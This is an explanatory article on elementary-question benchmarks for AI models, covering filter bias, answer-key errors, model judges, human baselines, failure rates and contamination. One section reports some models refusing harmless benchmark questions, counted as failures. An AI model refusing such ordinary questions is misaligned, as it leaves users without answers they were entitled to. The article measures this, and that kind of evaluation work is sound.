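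If a team reports how many candidates it tried and how often models failed them, readers can estimate how much the filter raised the failure rate. These numbers are available for Humanity's Last Exam, but Kelly and colleagues don't give them for their seed prompts. Even if they did, readers would learn little about how often models fail on ordinary questions, because the candidates were written in the hope that models would fail. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't a sample of everyday questions.

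### Which models the filter puts at a disadvantage

Filtering can also make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate: each always fails 100 of 1,000 candidate questions, including 40 that both fail. If a team keeps only the questions that A fails, A will score 0% on the resulting test and B will score 60%. If the team filters with B instead, the scores are reversed.

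This disadvantage comes from failures specific to the filtering model. If every model fails a question 5% of the time, it doesn't matter which model's failure got the question into the set, because each model will still fail 5% of the time when the team runs the question again.

Models from the filtering panel scored lower than their successors on Humanity's First Exam. On single runs, GPT-5.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 7 points behind Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 10 points behind Claude Opus 5. The filter may have contributed to these gaps, but newer models usually do better even without one, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

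Kelly and colleagues respond that 16 of the 18 models in their main results came out after they had finished collecting questions. The other two came out in the last week of collection and weren't part of the panel, so none of the 18 was used to filter the questions. But they acknowledge that outputs from models they evaluated informed the quality audit and the choice of which variant to drop, so the final set was not entirely independent of those models' results.

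The filter could also indirectly disadvantage newer models, because a company's new models may share weaknesses with its old ones. The full panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so if weaknesses do carry over, the questions will be harder for Google's and Anthropic's newer models than for OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took the top two places. They may be better at these tasks, but that would be easier to tell if the panel had included equal numbers of models from each company.

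Kelly and colleagues also note that the 18 models do about equally well on seeds and variants. This is weak evidence about the filter, because both kinds of prompt went through almost the same filter. A better check would include some candidates that every panel model had passed and compare the companies on those.

### Errors in the answer key

When models answer almost every question correctly, mistakes in the answer key can outnumber the models' own. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such mistakes in 15 older benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or made no sense. They call the results "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should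 be possible.

In one arithmetic problem, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the official answer was 2. In another, ten cattle stalls later become "the twenty stalls". In a reading test, a worker made a question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't", which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed or corrected | Average errors per model before | Average errors per model after |
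|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 250 | 72 | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| MMLU high school math | 270 | 2 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Winograd schemas | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

On SVAMP, the average model seemed to fail 6.3% of the questions, but it failed 1.6% on the cleaned version. Cleaning made little difference to the high school math questions and Winograd schemas, where most failures were real. In one schema, someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly because "it" gets full of ink. Most models failed to identify "it" as the coffee.

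The cleaning process can miss errors because Vendrow and colleagues checked a question only if a model disagreed with the official answer. A wrong official answer that every model also gave would go undetected. They therefore describe their error counts as lower bounds.

An error in the key limits how low a failure rate a test can measure. Suppose a share e of the questions have an official answer that no correct response matches, and a model's true failure rate on the other questions is f. The failure rate that the test reports is then

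e + (1 − e) × f

If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model appears to fail 1% of the time, and a model that really fails 0.1% of the time appears to fail 1.1% of the time. Running the questions more often doesn't help, because the wrong answers stay in the key.

The scores on Humanity's First Exam allow a rough estimate of how many such errors it could contain. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had a pass@4 of 98.4%, so it got at most eight prompts wrong on all six runs. A prompt with a wrong official answer would normally be among those eight, unless the model happened to give the same wrong answer. If all eight were faulty and in different families, a perfect model could score only 94.1% on family pass^4. The highest actual score was 92.4%, so eight errors could account for most of the gap between the best model and 100%.

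Most of those eight prompts are probably not faulty, since the questions had already been audited. Other models' results can also help show that a suspicious prompt is sound. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but 30 of the 108 runs on that variant matched the official answer, which would be unlikely if that answer were wrong.

### Auditing a model judge

Humanity's First Exam uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at temperature zero, to judge whether each response matches the answer key. The model receives the question, the final response and the official answer, and returns "Yes" or "No". Its instructions are to accept equivalent answers, such as "ten" for 10 or 180 minutes for 3 hours.

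Comparing two short answers is usually much easier than solving the problem. But some questions have a list of requirements instead of a single answer. The instructions give the example of a response that must contain exactly ten words. To mark it, the judge has to count words, which is the kind of task the benchmark tests. A short program like those ObviousBench uses would mark such questions more reliably.

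Kelly and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to check the marking. Claude read one rejected answer from each of the 1,492 cases in which a model had given at least one wrong answer to a prompt. The team weighted the results by the number of wrong answers in each case and found that about 3% of rejected answers, or roughly 0.3% of all runs, were possibly correct or defensible.

This result is also reassuring about the answer key. A prompt with a wrong official answer could produce up to 108 false failures, one for each run of each model. The audit flagged the equivalent of about 170 runs, which is less than the maximum from two such prompts. If the flagged runs are concentrated in one or two families, they lower the average family pass^4 by about one point, compared with about five if they are scattered at random.

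However, the auditor may miss errors on questions it can't answer itself. Claude Fable 5.2 failed some of the picture questions in the same benchmark. If it miscounts the keys in a picture and the official answer is the same wrong number, it won't detect the error. Its input also included the official answer, which might have made it more likely to agree with the original mark.

The team had a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, repeat the analysis, which included assigning a cause to each failure. The two judges chose the same cause in 84% of cases. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on one judge's biases, but both models could make the same mistake. The team spot-checked the labels by hand but did not do a full human validation.

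A larger gap is that the audit covered only rejected answers, not the roughly 52,900 that Gemini accepted. If 1% of the accepted answers were wrong, there would be about 530 more failures, an increase of 9%. A team can find both kinds of marking error by giving the judge a mixture of answers that people have already marked as right or wrong. Li and colleagues did something similar with 480 known answers for the car wash study. BrainBench also uses a model judge. Tang says its marks were validated against human ones but doesn't name the judge or report how often the two agreed.

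### Public and private questions

If a benchmark is public, anyone can check its questions, but developers can also train models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. To prevent this, Philip keeps all the questions in *Simple Bench* private and relies on specialists to vet them. BrainBench is fully public, so readers can judge whether the three questions that no model got right are fair.

Humanity's First Exam is about one-fifth public. To choose that fifth, Kelly and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing, called the two-parameter logistic model. It estimates the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly as

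P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 3, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 95% of the time, and a model one unit below succeeds 5% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the question is much less useful for telling which model is better.

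The team fitted this formula to 84,864 answers from 26 combinations of model and reasoning effort. They grouped the 136 seed prompts by skill and difficulty and took the most discriminating fifth of each group. They published these 28 seeds and their variants, 112 prompts in total, and kept the other 432 prompts private.

The public part ranks models almost exactly as the whole benchmark does, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Some of this agreement is expected, because the public questions are part of the whole and the team chose ones that separate models well. A similar ranking also doesn't guarantee similar scores. The public part has only 28 families, so the margin of error on family pass^4 would be about 2.2 times as large, or around ±14 points for Gemini 4 Carbon instead of ±6.4. An outsider who runs the public questions can therefore detect only large differences between models.

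Outsiders have to trust Google DeepMind on the private questions, and it is also one of the companies being tested. It wrote the questions and used Gemini to generate most of the pictures, help audit the data and mark the answers. It also has to keep the private questions away from the people and systems that train Gemini.

The results don't show an obvious bias towards Google. Two OpenAI models came first and second, and models from other companies had the best scores on questions with pictures, where familiarity with Gemini's images might have helped most. But a smaller advantage could affect close rankings. An outside group could test for this by marking the same answers with a different judge and comparing scores on Gemini's pictures with scores on photographs.

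## Are the questions easy for people?

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the same questions under stated conditions. The tests in the previous sections vary widely in how good their baselines are:

| Test | People | Accuracy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car wash question | 10,000 | 71.5% | One question, two buttons |
| Humanity's First Exam, 315 candidate seed prompts | Four per prompt | 80.3% | Own pace, pen and paper, no other tools |
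| Humanity's First Exam, the 136 seed prompts kept | Same answers | 90.8% | Same conditions |
| SimpleBench | Nine | 83.7% | Six options per question |
| BrainBench | None | Unknown | None |

On every test with a human baseline, people gave mostly correct answers, which fits the definition of a human-easy question. But they were wrong at least 9% of the time on each test, and more than a quarter of the time on the car wash question.

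### How people answered the car wash question

The most common objection to the car wash test was that people would fail it too. To check, Opper worked with Rapidata, a company that collects answers from large numbers of people. Rapidata showed 10,000 people the same wording the models had received and let them choose "drive" or "walk". Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", fewer than Wunderlich had expected.

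With 10,000 answers, chance adds less than one percentage point of uncertainty either way. Inattention is a bigger concern. Some people probably pressed a button without reading, and they would have picked "drive" half the time. If everyone else answered correctly, 57% of the participants would have had to press at random to bring the total down to 71.5%. If 20% pressed at random, 77% of the others chose "drive". Inattention could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

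Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which answered the same question correctly in 7 of 10 runs, is about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once, so the human result of 71.5% doesn't show whether one person's answers would vary too. The result would be the same if every person had a 71.5% chance of being right or if 71.5% of people were always right and the rest always wrong.

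### Selecting questions with the raters' own answers

For Humanity's First Exam, four people tried each candidate seed prompt. Kelly and colleagues allowed them a pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and banned calculators, web search, AI, word counters, and copying and pasting. The median time per seed was 1.5 minutes.

People gave 248 wrong answers out of 1,260, and a reviewer attributed 244 of them to the person rather than the question. Three of the four people asked about a made-up event answered with the name of a real treaty. On another question, three of four added or left out a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. A question that most raters get wrong is not human-easy, even if the raters are at fault, and the team removed every seed that fewer than three of four raters had solved.

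This rule accounts for the whole rise from 80.3% to 90.8%. Raters had been right only 39% of the time on the 64 seeds it removed. The later quality audit removed another 115, but accuracy on the remaining seeds stayed at 90.8%.

The higher figure is probably too optimistic, because it is calculated from the same answers that were used to select the seeds. Suppose all 315 seeds were equally hard, with an 80.3% chance of a correct answer. By luck, about 82% of them would get three or four correct answers and be kept. The raters' accuracy on those seeds would appear to be 88%, but new raters would still score 80.3% on them.

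The real seeds differ in difficulty, so the rule did remove harder ones. All four raters solved 50.5% of the seeds, and exactly three raters solved another 29.2%. If difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, these shares give a rough estimate that new raters would score 85% on the final seeds.

*An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (Jilk, 2021) describes a way to avoid this problem. One group of people tries out the questions, and a new group then takes the test alongside the machine. Jilk suggests keeping open-ended questions with an average human score between 75% and 90%, and setting the range somewhat higher for multiple choice because people can guess. The car wash question would be too hard by this standard, but it would have about a 68% chance of being kept under the three-of-four rule.

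### Small and missing baselines

SimpleBench's baseline comes from nine people, and Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes it as provisional. According to Tabbit, a website that summarizes the SimpleBench page, each person answered 25 randomly chosen questions. All nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics.

Nine people answered 25 questions each, giving 225 answers, about one for every question in the set. Even if the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. It is probably larger, because some people are better at trick questions than others. Philip reported that people scored higher than every model, with Claude Fable 1.8 points behind. Claude Fable 5.1 later scored 2.9 points above the human baseline. Both gaps are too small to show whether people or the model did better.

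Tang designed BrainBench's questions so that an average adult could answer them within seconds, but acknowledges that the test has no formal human baseline. Several of its categories target mistakes that people also commonly make, such as believing folk misconceptions about physics, underestimating exponential growth, and assuming that a surgeon is male. The Rapidata result is another reason to doubt that the questions are easy for people, since BrainBench includes questions much like the car wash one.

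*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists information that would help readers judge these baselines. Developers who follow it report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, they explain why and offer another point of comparison. Kelly and colleagues describe the tools and time limits clearly, but their description of the baseline omits the total number of raters and how they were recruited.

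### How the conditions change the score

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. It found no human baseline in 52 of them, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

To measure how much such details matter, the team then drew 960 questions from ten benchmarks and had 153 people answer them. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Most trials had two options, so guessing would score 50% on those.

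| | Question only after the image | Question before the image too |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Image shown for as long as the person likes | 75.8% | 81.0% |

On one benchmark, people scored 24 points higher under the best conditions than under the worst. The conditions also affect how models compare with people. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people who only glimpsed the image, but just six scored higher than people who knew the question and had unlimited time.

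Some published human baselines were much higher than the accuracy the team measured. On V*, which asks about small details in large images, the published human accuracy was 98.95%, while people in this study reached 60.6% under the best conditions. The details may have been too small to see at the size shown. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, letting people take their time, and letting them zoom in when small details matter. They also recommend giving people the same questions, answer options and scoring as the models.

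The rules on tools can matter just as much. A person reversing a string of letters without copying and pasting must write it out by hand, and can make a mistake despite knowing exactly what to do. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they banned tools because the models had none. This makes the comparison fairer but less informative about how people would do the same task at work.

Whether the questions seem easy can depend even more on the choice of statistic. In *H-ARC* (2024), online workers tried 800 visual puzzles from a test of abstract reasoning. The average person solved 76.2% of one half of the puzzles and 64.2% of the other, but at least one person solved 790 of the 800 within three attempts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a related change to a newer test. The organisers had used the second-best person's result as the human baseline,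 but they switched to a more typical performance because a single lucky run could set the standard.

### Do people and models find the same things hard?

On Humanity's First Exam, people were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic seeds (76%) and most accurate on seeds about vision (84%). The order was reversed for models. Across 19 subcategories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders and 0 no relationship. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in images were relatively easy for people but hard for models.

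The correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 19 subcategories, and its 95% interval is roughly −0.85 to −0.26. The human figures also cover all 315 candidate seeds, while the model figures cover only the 136 that remained. However, the five models the team used while writing the questions showed the same order across all 315.

The way the team collected questions may have made the contrast stronger, because each seed had to make at least one model fail. Models are good at logical deduction, so writers probably needed longer or more confusing puzzles to make one fail, and such puzzles are harder for people too. Models fail more easily at counting objects, so a simple picture could be enough. A set of questions written without this filter would show how much of the contrast remains.

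In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 models to choose between two endings for short scenes about everyday cause and effect. People averaged 71%, and they did badly on mostly the same categories as Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, with a correlation of 0.89. More accurate models, such as GPT-5.2 at 87%, resembled people less because they avoided many common human mistakes.

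In one scene, a pot of stew is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The official answer is that the stew gets colder, but fewer than 1% of people chose it. When the scene had coffee instead of stew, 79% chose the answer that it gets colder. People may have assumed that the stove was mentioned because somebody was heating the stew, which is a reasonable way to read a story. Scores on questions like this depend on whether the official answer allows for such assumptions.

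How hard a question is for people is also a poor predictor of how hard it is for models in the final version of Humanity's First Exam. Models scored 89% on the 86 seeds that all four raters had solved and 93% on seeds that one rater had missed. At least one model failed on 60 of those 86 seeds, so the failures do not come only from questions that people found hard.

### The dispute over simple sentences

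A disagreement about reading comprehension shows how much a result can depend on the human baseline. In 2024, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues tested models on 40 short items. One item stated that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. They found that the models were less accurate than people and often changed their answers when asked the same question again.

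Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that people had scored 90% in the original study because they could look back at the sentences. They gave the same items to 120 people. Those who saw the sentences and the question together scored 85.2%, while those who saw the question only after the sentences had disappeared scored 73.0%. The second group scored lower than Falcon-180B-Chat (76%) and GPT-4 (81%).

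The main difference between the two studies was therefore whether people could look back at the sentences while answering. Goldberg and colleagues argue that people reread mainly when they have not understood, so a test of comprehension should prevent rereading. But a model can use the whole text while it answers, so a person who can't look back has a harder task. When people could see the sentences, they still did better than GPT-4. OpenAI's o1, a newer model, answered every item correctly.

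Goldberg and colleagues also objected to some of the scoring. In 40% of the items, the question is about an action that people often return, such as a kiss or a hug. If Mary kissed Alice, the official answer to whether Mary was kissed is "no", though a reader might assume that Alice kissed her back. People and the weaker models made more errors on these items. Two coders re-marked the models' longer answers and judged that the original marking was wrong or too harsh on 25% of them.

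The 2025 study did not ask people or models the same question repeatedly, so it could not settle the claim about unstable answers. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) asked each question three times in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, which tested 480 people and three models in 12 languages. People could see the sentences while answering. The team includes two researchers from the original study.

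In English, people were right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for Grok-3, 82% for GPT-4o and 75% for DeepSeek-V3. Moskvina and colleagues also measured stability. They counted an item as stable if all three answers were right or all three were wrong, so a stable model could still be consistently wrong. Grok-3 was more stable than people in nine of the 12 languages and DeepSeek-V3 in seven, while GPT-4o was usually less stable.

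These three models are old, so the accuracy gap may not apply to current ones. The human score may also be somewhat too high, because the team replaced 39 participants who failed attention checks, didn't finish the test, or answered unusually quickly or slowly. Even after screening, people sometimes gave both a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

### Would people get all 16 answers right?

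Family pass^4, the main score in Humanity's First Exam, requires correct answers on all 16 attempts, four at each of four related prompts. Nobody has measured it for people. Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the seed prompts, and each person answered a given seed once.

As a rough estimate, if the variants are as easy for people as the seeds and each answer independently has a 90.8% chance of being right, the chance of 16 correct answers is 0.908¹⁶, or about 21%. That would put people between the two lowest-scoring of the 18 models. Using the estimate of 85% for new raters, the chance would be only 7%.

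Human slips are probably not independent, however. Someone who misunderstands a question is likely to misunderstand it again, and some people are more careful than others. Studdiford and Lupyan found evidence of this when they gave a second group of 70 people some of the questions twice. The odds of a wrong second answer were 3.84 times as high after a wrong first answer, and accuracy on the two attempts correlated at 0.60. People also defended some of their wrong answers.

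If errors tend to recur on the same prompts, more of the families will have no errors at all. The table keeps accuracy at 90.8% and changes only how the errors are distributed:

| Assumption | Chance of 16 correct answers |
|---|---|
| Every answer is independent | 21% |
| A person's answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, and different prompts are independent | 50% |
| A person always gets the same answer right or wrong, and different prompts are independent | 68% |
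| A person gets either the whole family right every time or the whole family wrong every time | 91% |

The correlation in the second row comes from Studdiford and Lupyan's harder questions, so that row is only an illustration. All four rows also leave out boredom, which could make people less accurate as the test goes on, and practice, which could help them.

A study could measure human family pass^4 on the 28 families that Google DeepMind has published. It would need new raters, because those who helped select the questions would inflate the result. Each rater could take seven families and answer their 28 prompts once in each of four sessions. At about a minute per answer, this would take each person just under two hours, and 40 people would provide ten results for every family.

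The sessions should be weeks apart, with the prompts in a different order each time, because people, unlike models, remember their earlier answers. Goldberg and colleagues warn that people may also take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong, so the researchers should explain the repetition in advance. Paying half the raters a bonus for accuracy would help show whether errors come from carelessness or real difficulty.

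## How often do current models fail, and has that changed?

As of November 2026, the best models fail about 2% to 4% of runs on a set of elementary questions built to expose failures. The figure comes from Humanity's First Exam, for which Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each of 544 prompts. Across all 18 models, 5,823 of the 58,752 runs failed, or about 10%.

The table shows 12 of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort tested. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 runs on a family of four related prompts are correct.

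| Model | Failed runs | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.3% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.4% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 25.6% |
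| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 18.6% |

The top five models are right on 96% to 98% of single runs, but their family pass^4 averages 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4, because each family gives a model 16 chances to fail. If each model's failures were spread evenly over all runs, Claude Opus 5.5 would score about 23% on family pass^4 and GPT-6.2 Astra about 70%, a gap of 47 points. Their actual scores are higher because each model's failures are concentrated on certain prompts.

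A company's flagship doesn't always score highest. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.3 points above the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 4.6 points above Claude Opus 5.5. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is 6 to 8 points.

### Consistent and intermittent failures

Consistent failures account for about half of the average shortfall in family pass^4, but individual models can be far from this average.

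Only one breakdown of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers fits the published percentages. The model was right on all six runs for 530 prompts and wrong on all six for 11. It was also wrong on five runs of one prompt and on one run each of two others. The 11 prompts it always got wrong account for 66 of its 73 wrong answers, or 90%.

GPT-6.2 Sol had at most eight consistent failures, fewer than GPT-6.2 Astra, but many more intermittent ones. The intermittent failures account for at least 41 of Sol's 89 wrong answers and explain why its family pass^4 is lower than Astra's. Sol gave the accepted answer at least once on three or more of the prompts that Astra always got wrong, which suggests that errors in the answer key don't explain all of Astra's failures.

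Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failed run had failures on exactly one of their four prompts, and the model was right on all six runs of the other three.

Failing one prompt is also a weak predictor of failing the related ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on individual prompts averages 93.8%. If failures on the four prompts of a family were unrelated, the model's family pass^4 would be about 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The actual figure is 80.5%, only slightly higher. For the rest of the top 12, the difference is between 1.9 and 7.8 points.

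Models from different companies often fail the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of failed runs on average. The share would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family. In the spatial family where 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, that variant accounted for 78 failed runs and the other three prompts for 11 combined.

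### Do the models lack the ability?

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail, it is rarely because they lack the underlying ability. Their main evidence is that family pass@4, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 runs on a family, is between 99.3% and 100% for the top 12 models.

Family pass@4 is a very lenient measure. A model that always miscounts three of the four pictures in a family and always gets the fourth right still scores 100%. GPT-6 Luna fails a quarter of all runs but scores 98.5%. A high score shows that a model can solve some version of nearly every task, but not that it can solve the particular prompt it got wrong.

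The results for individual prompts are more informative. When a model gets a prompt wrong on one run and right on five, it can evidently do the task, unless the answer is easy to guess. Such failures happen because the model uses its ability unreliably.

When a model gets one prompt wrong on every run but always gets the related prompts right, the cause is more likely a narrow gap in ability than random error. For example, a model may count objects correctly when they stand apart but miscount them when they overlap, so calling this skill "counting" makes it sound broader than it is. Models from different companies also tend to fail the same prompt, which suggests that something in the prompt itself is difficult, since random errors would be spread more evenly.

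By this reading, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures are narrow gaps, while a typical model in the test has both problems.

### Refusals and cut-off answers

In 95% of the 5,823 failed runs, the model gave a wrong answer. It refused to answer in 3% and reached the limit on output length before answering in 2%. Technical errors caused about 0.1% of the failures.

All the refusals came from Anthropic's models, with the highest rates for Claude Fable 5.1 (1.9% of runs) and Claude Opus 5.5 (1.6%). Claude Fable 5.2 refused on 0.6%. The length limit mainly affected Claude Haiku 5.5, which can generate very long reasoning. It reached the limit on only 2.0% of runs, but these failures affected about one family in seven.

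Counting all these runs as correct would raise family pass^4 by 2.4 to 5.0 points for Anthropic's five models. Only three pairs of neighbouring models would swap places in the ranking.

Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because a model has no good reason to refuse harmless questions. This is fair for measuring how often a user gets the right answer. But wrong counts are usually harder to notice than refusals. A company that processes forms automatically could send every refusal to staff, but it would process the wrong counts as if they were correct.

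### Newer models on the same questions

Kelly and colleagues also tested 11 older models. The table compares older and newer models from the same product line, leaving out the five that were on the filtering panel.

| Older model | Failed runs | Newer model | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8% | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | GPT-6.1 Terra | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.1% | GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% |
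| Claude Opus 5 | 18.7% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.4% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.2% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.9% |

In five of the seven pairs, the newer model fails less than half as often as the older one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 only about two months apart. The Luna models, the smallest in OpenAI's range, are the only pair in which the newer model did worse, though the difference is slight and within the margin of error.

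These comparisons may exaggerate the progress somewhat, because the older models are closer relatives of the panel models.

### Two years of SimpleBench

SimpleBench has a longer record. It has roughly 200 questions about everyday situations that contain a trap. About 40% test spatial reasoning, 10% involve time, 25% involve social situations and 25% use misleading wording. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. According to Epoch AI, the reported score is a model's average accuracy over five runs.

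The table lists successive high scores on SimpleBench. The older ones come from its November 2025 leaderboard, and the latest from a copy of the leaderboard that Tabbit made on September 8, 2026.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 27.5% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (updated) | June 2025 | 62.4% |
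| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about the same as guessing. The best model's failure rate fell from 58% with o1-preview to 13% with Claude Fable 5.1, roughly halving each year.

Progress was not completely steady. GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, below the older GPT-5's 56.7%, although chance could explain a gap of that size on about 200 questions. The top two models in September, one of which was GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, were effectively tied for the same reason.

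When Claude Fable scored 81.9% earlier in 2026, SimpleBench's website still said that people outperformed every tested model. By November 21, that claim had been struck out, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle. According to Tabbit, the best of the nine people scored 95.4%, higher than any model on the September leaderboard. With about 25 questions per person, that is roughly one mistake.

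The leaderboard gives only averages, so the share of questions that Claude Fable 5.1 would answer correctly five times in a row could be anywhere from 49% to 86.6%.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on BrainBench

Scores have improved similarly on BrainBench, the set of 100 questions that Tang organized by type of trap. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released nearly two years later, scored 70.7%. The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, reached 80.3%.

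Consistency also improved. GPT-4o answered 27% of the questions correctly on every run, and GPT-5.4 answered 63% correctly on every run. Dividing each figure by the model's accuracy gives 0.68 and 0.89, so GPT-5.4's correct answers were also more repeatable. Both consistency figures probably come from three runs per question rather than ten.

Within a generation, model size made less difference to accuracy. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored the same. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74.3%, three points below Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning. But Haiku answered only 58% of the questions correctly on every run, compared with 71% for Opus. Running each question once would not have shown this difference.

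### When larger models did worse

In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run by Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven tasks won prizes. In one of them, the model has to complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", the ending they had seen many times in training.

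Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested the PaLM family of models on the 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell as the models grew and then rose again at the largest size. Accuracy still fell steadily with size on four tasks and rose steadily on one.

For most of these tasks, the downward trend did not continue. This can't be because PaLM had seen the winning entries, since Google announced the model in April 2022, before the contest opened that June. For newer models and more famous questions, the dates rarely rule out that explanation so clearly.

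### Why does a known failure disappear?

A model may stop failing a well-known question because it has improved generally, because its training data included the question and its answer, or because its developer worked on that type of mistake. Researchers call the second case *contamination*. These explanations predict different results on other questions:

| Explanation | The published question | New questions with the same trap | Unrelated easy questions |
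|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | Fewer failures |
| Contamination | Fewer failures | Little change | No change |
| Targeted fix | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | Little change |

A rising score on a fixed test can't show whether the model has improved, its developers have optimized it for the test, or both. A January 2026 commentary from the University of Sydney says that developers are "essentially cramming for the exam" when they optimize models for leaderboards, and cites the steep rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Developers do have a motive to cram, but scores would also rise if the models were getting better.

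New versions of a question are a better test of memorization. A model that had memorized the seed prompts of Humanity's First Exam should do clearly better on them than on the variants, but for the top 12 models, pass^4 differs by at most 4.5 points between the two. The models had little opportunity to memorize either kind, because the team wrote the questions in 2026 and published none until November 24.

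The improvement from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is therefore hard to attribute to answers being available on the web. Most of the gain came from questions about pictures and positions, so Anthropic may have worked specifically on vision. A fix that covers so many tasks is hard to distinguish from general improvement, and users benefit either way.

Translating a test also creates a new version of it. Tang ran BrainBench in Chinese, where GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, the same as in English, and GPT-4o scored 37.0%. GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4o grew from 31.0 points in English to 33.7 in Chinese, but it should have shrunk if GPT-5.4 had merely learned the English wording of known puzzles. This is only moderate evidence against contamination, because a model can learn an answer in one language and give it in another.

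Opper's later polls on the car wash question didn't include new questions with the same trap. A tester could check for contamination by asking a model that failed in February and its successor about both the car wash and getting new tires across the street. If the successor passes the first question but still fails the second, contamination is the likely reason it passed the first.

A targeted fix can also overcorrect and make a model recommend driving on trips that don't need a car. Paired scoring would detect this error, but the error doesn't prove that anyone attempted a fix. In Li and colleagues' paired test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes answered as if a constraint applied when it was absent, and both models were already available when the question spread in February.

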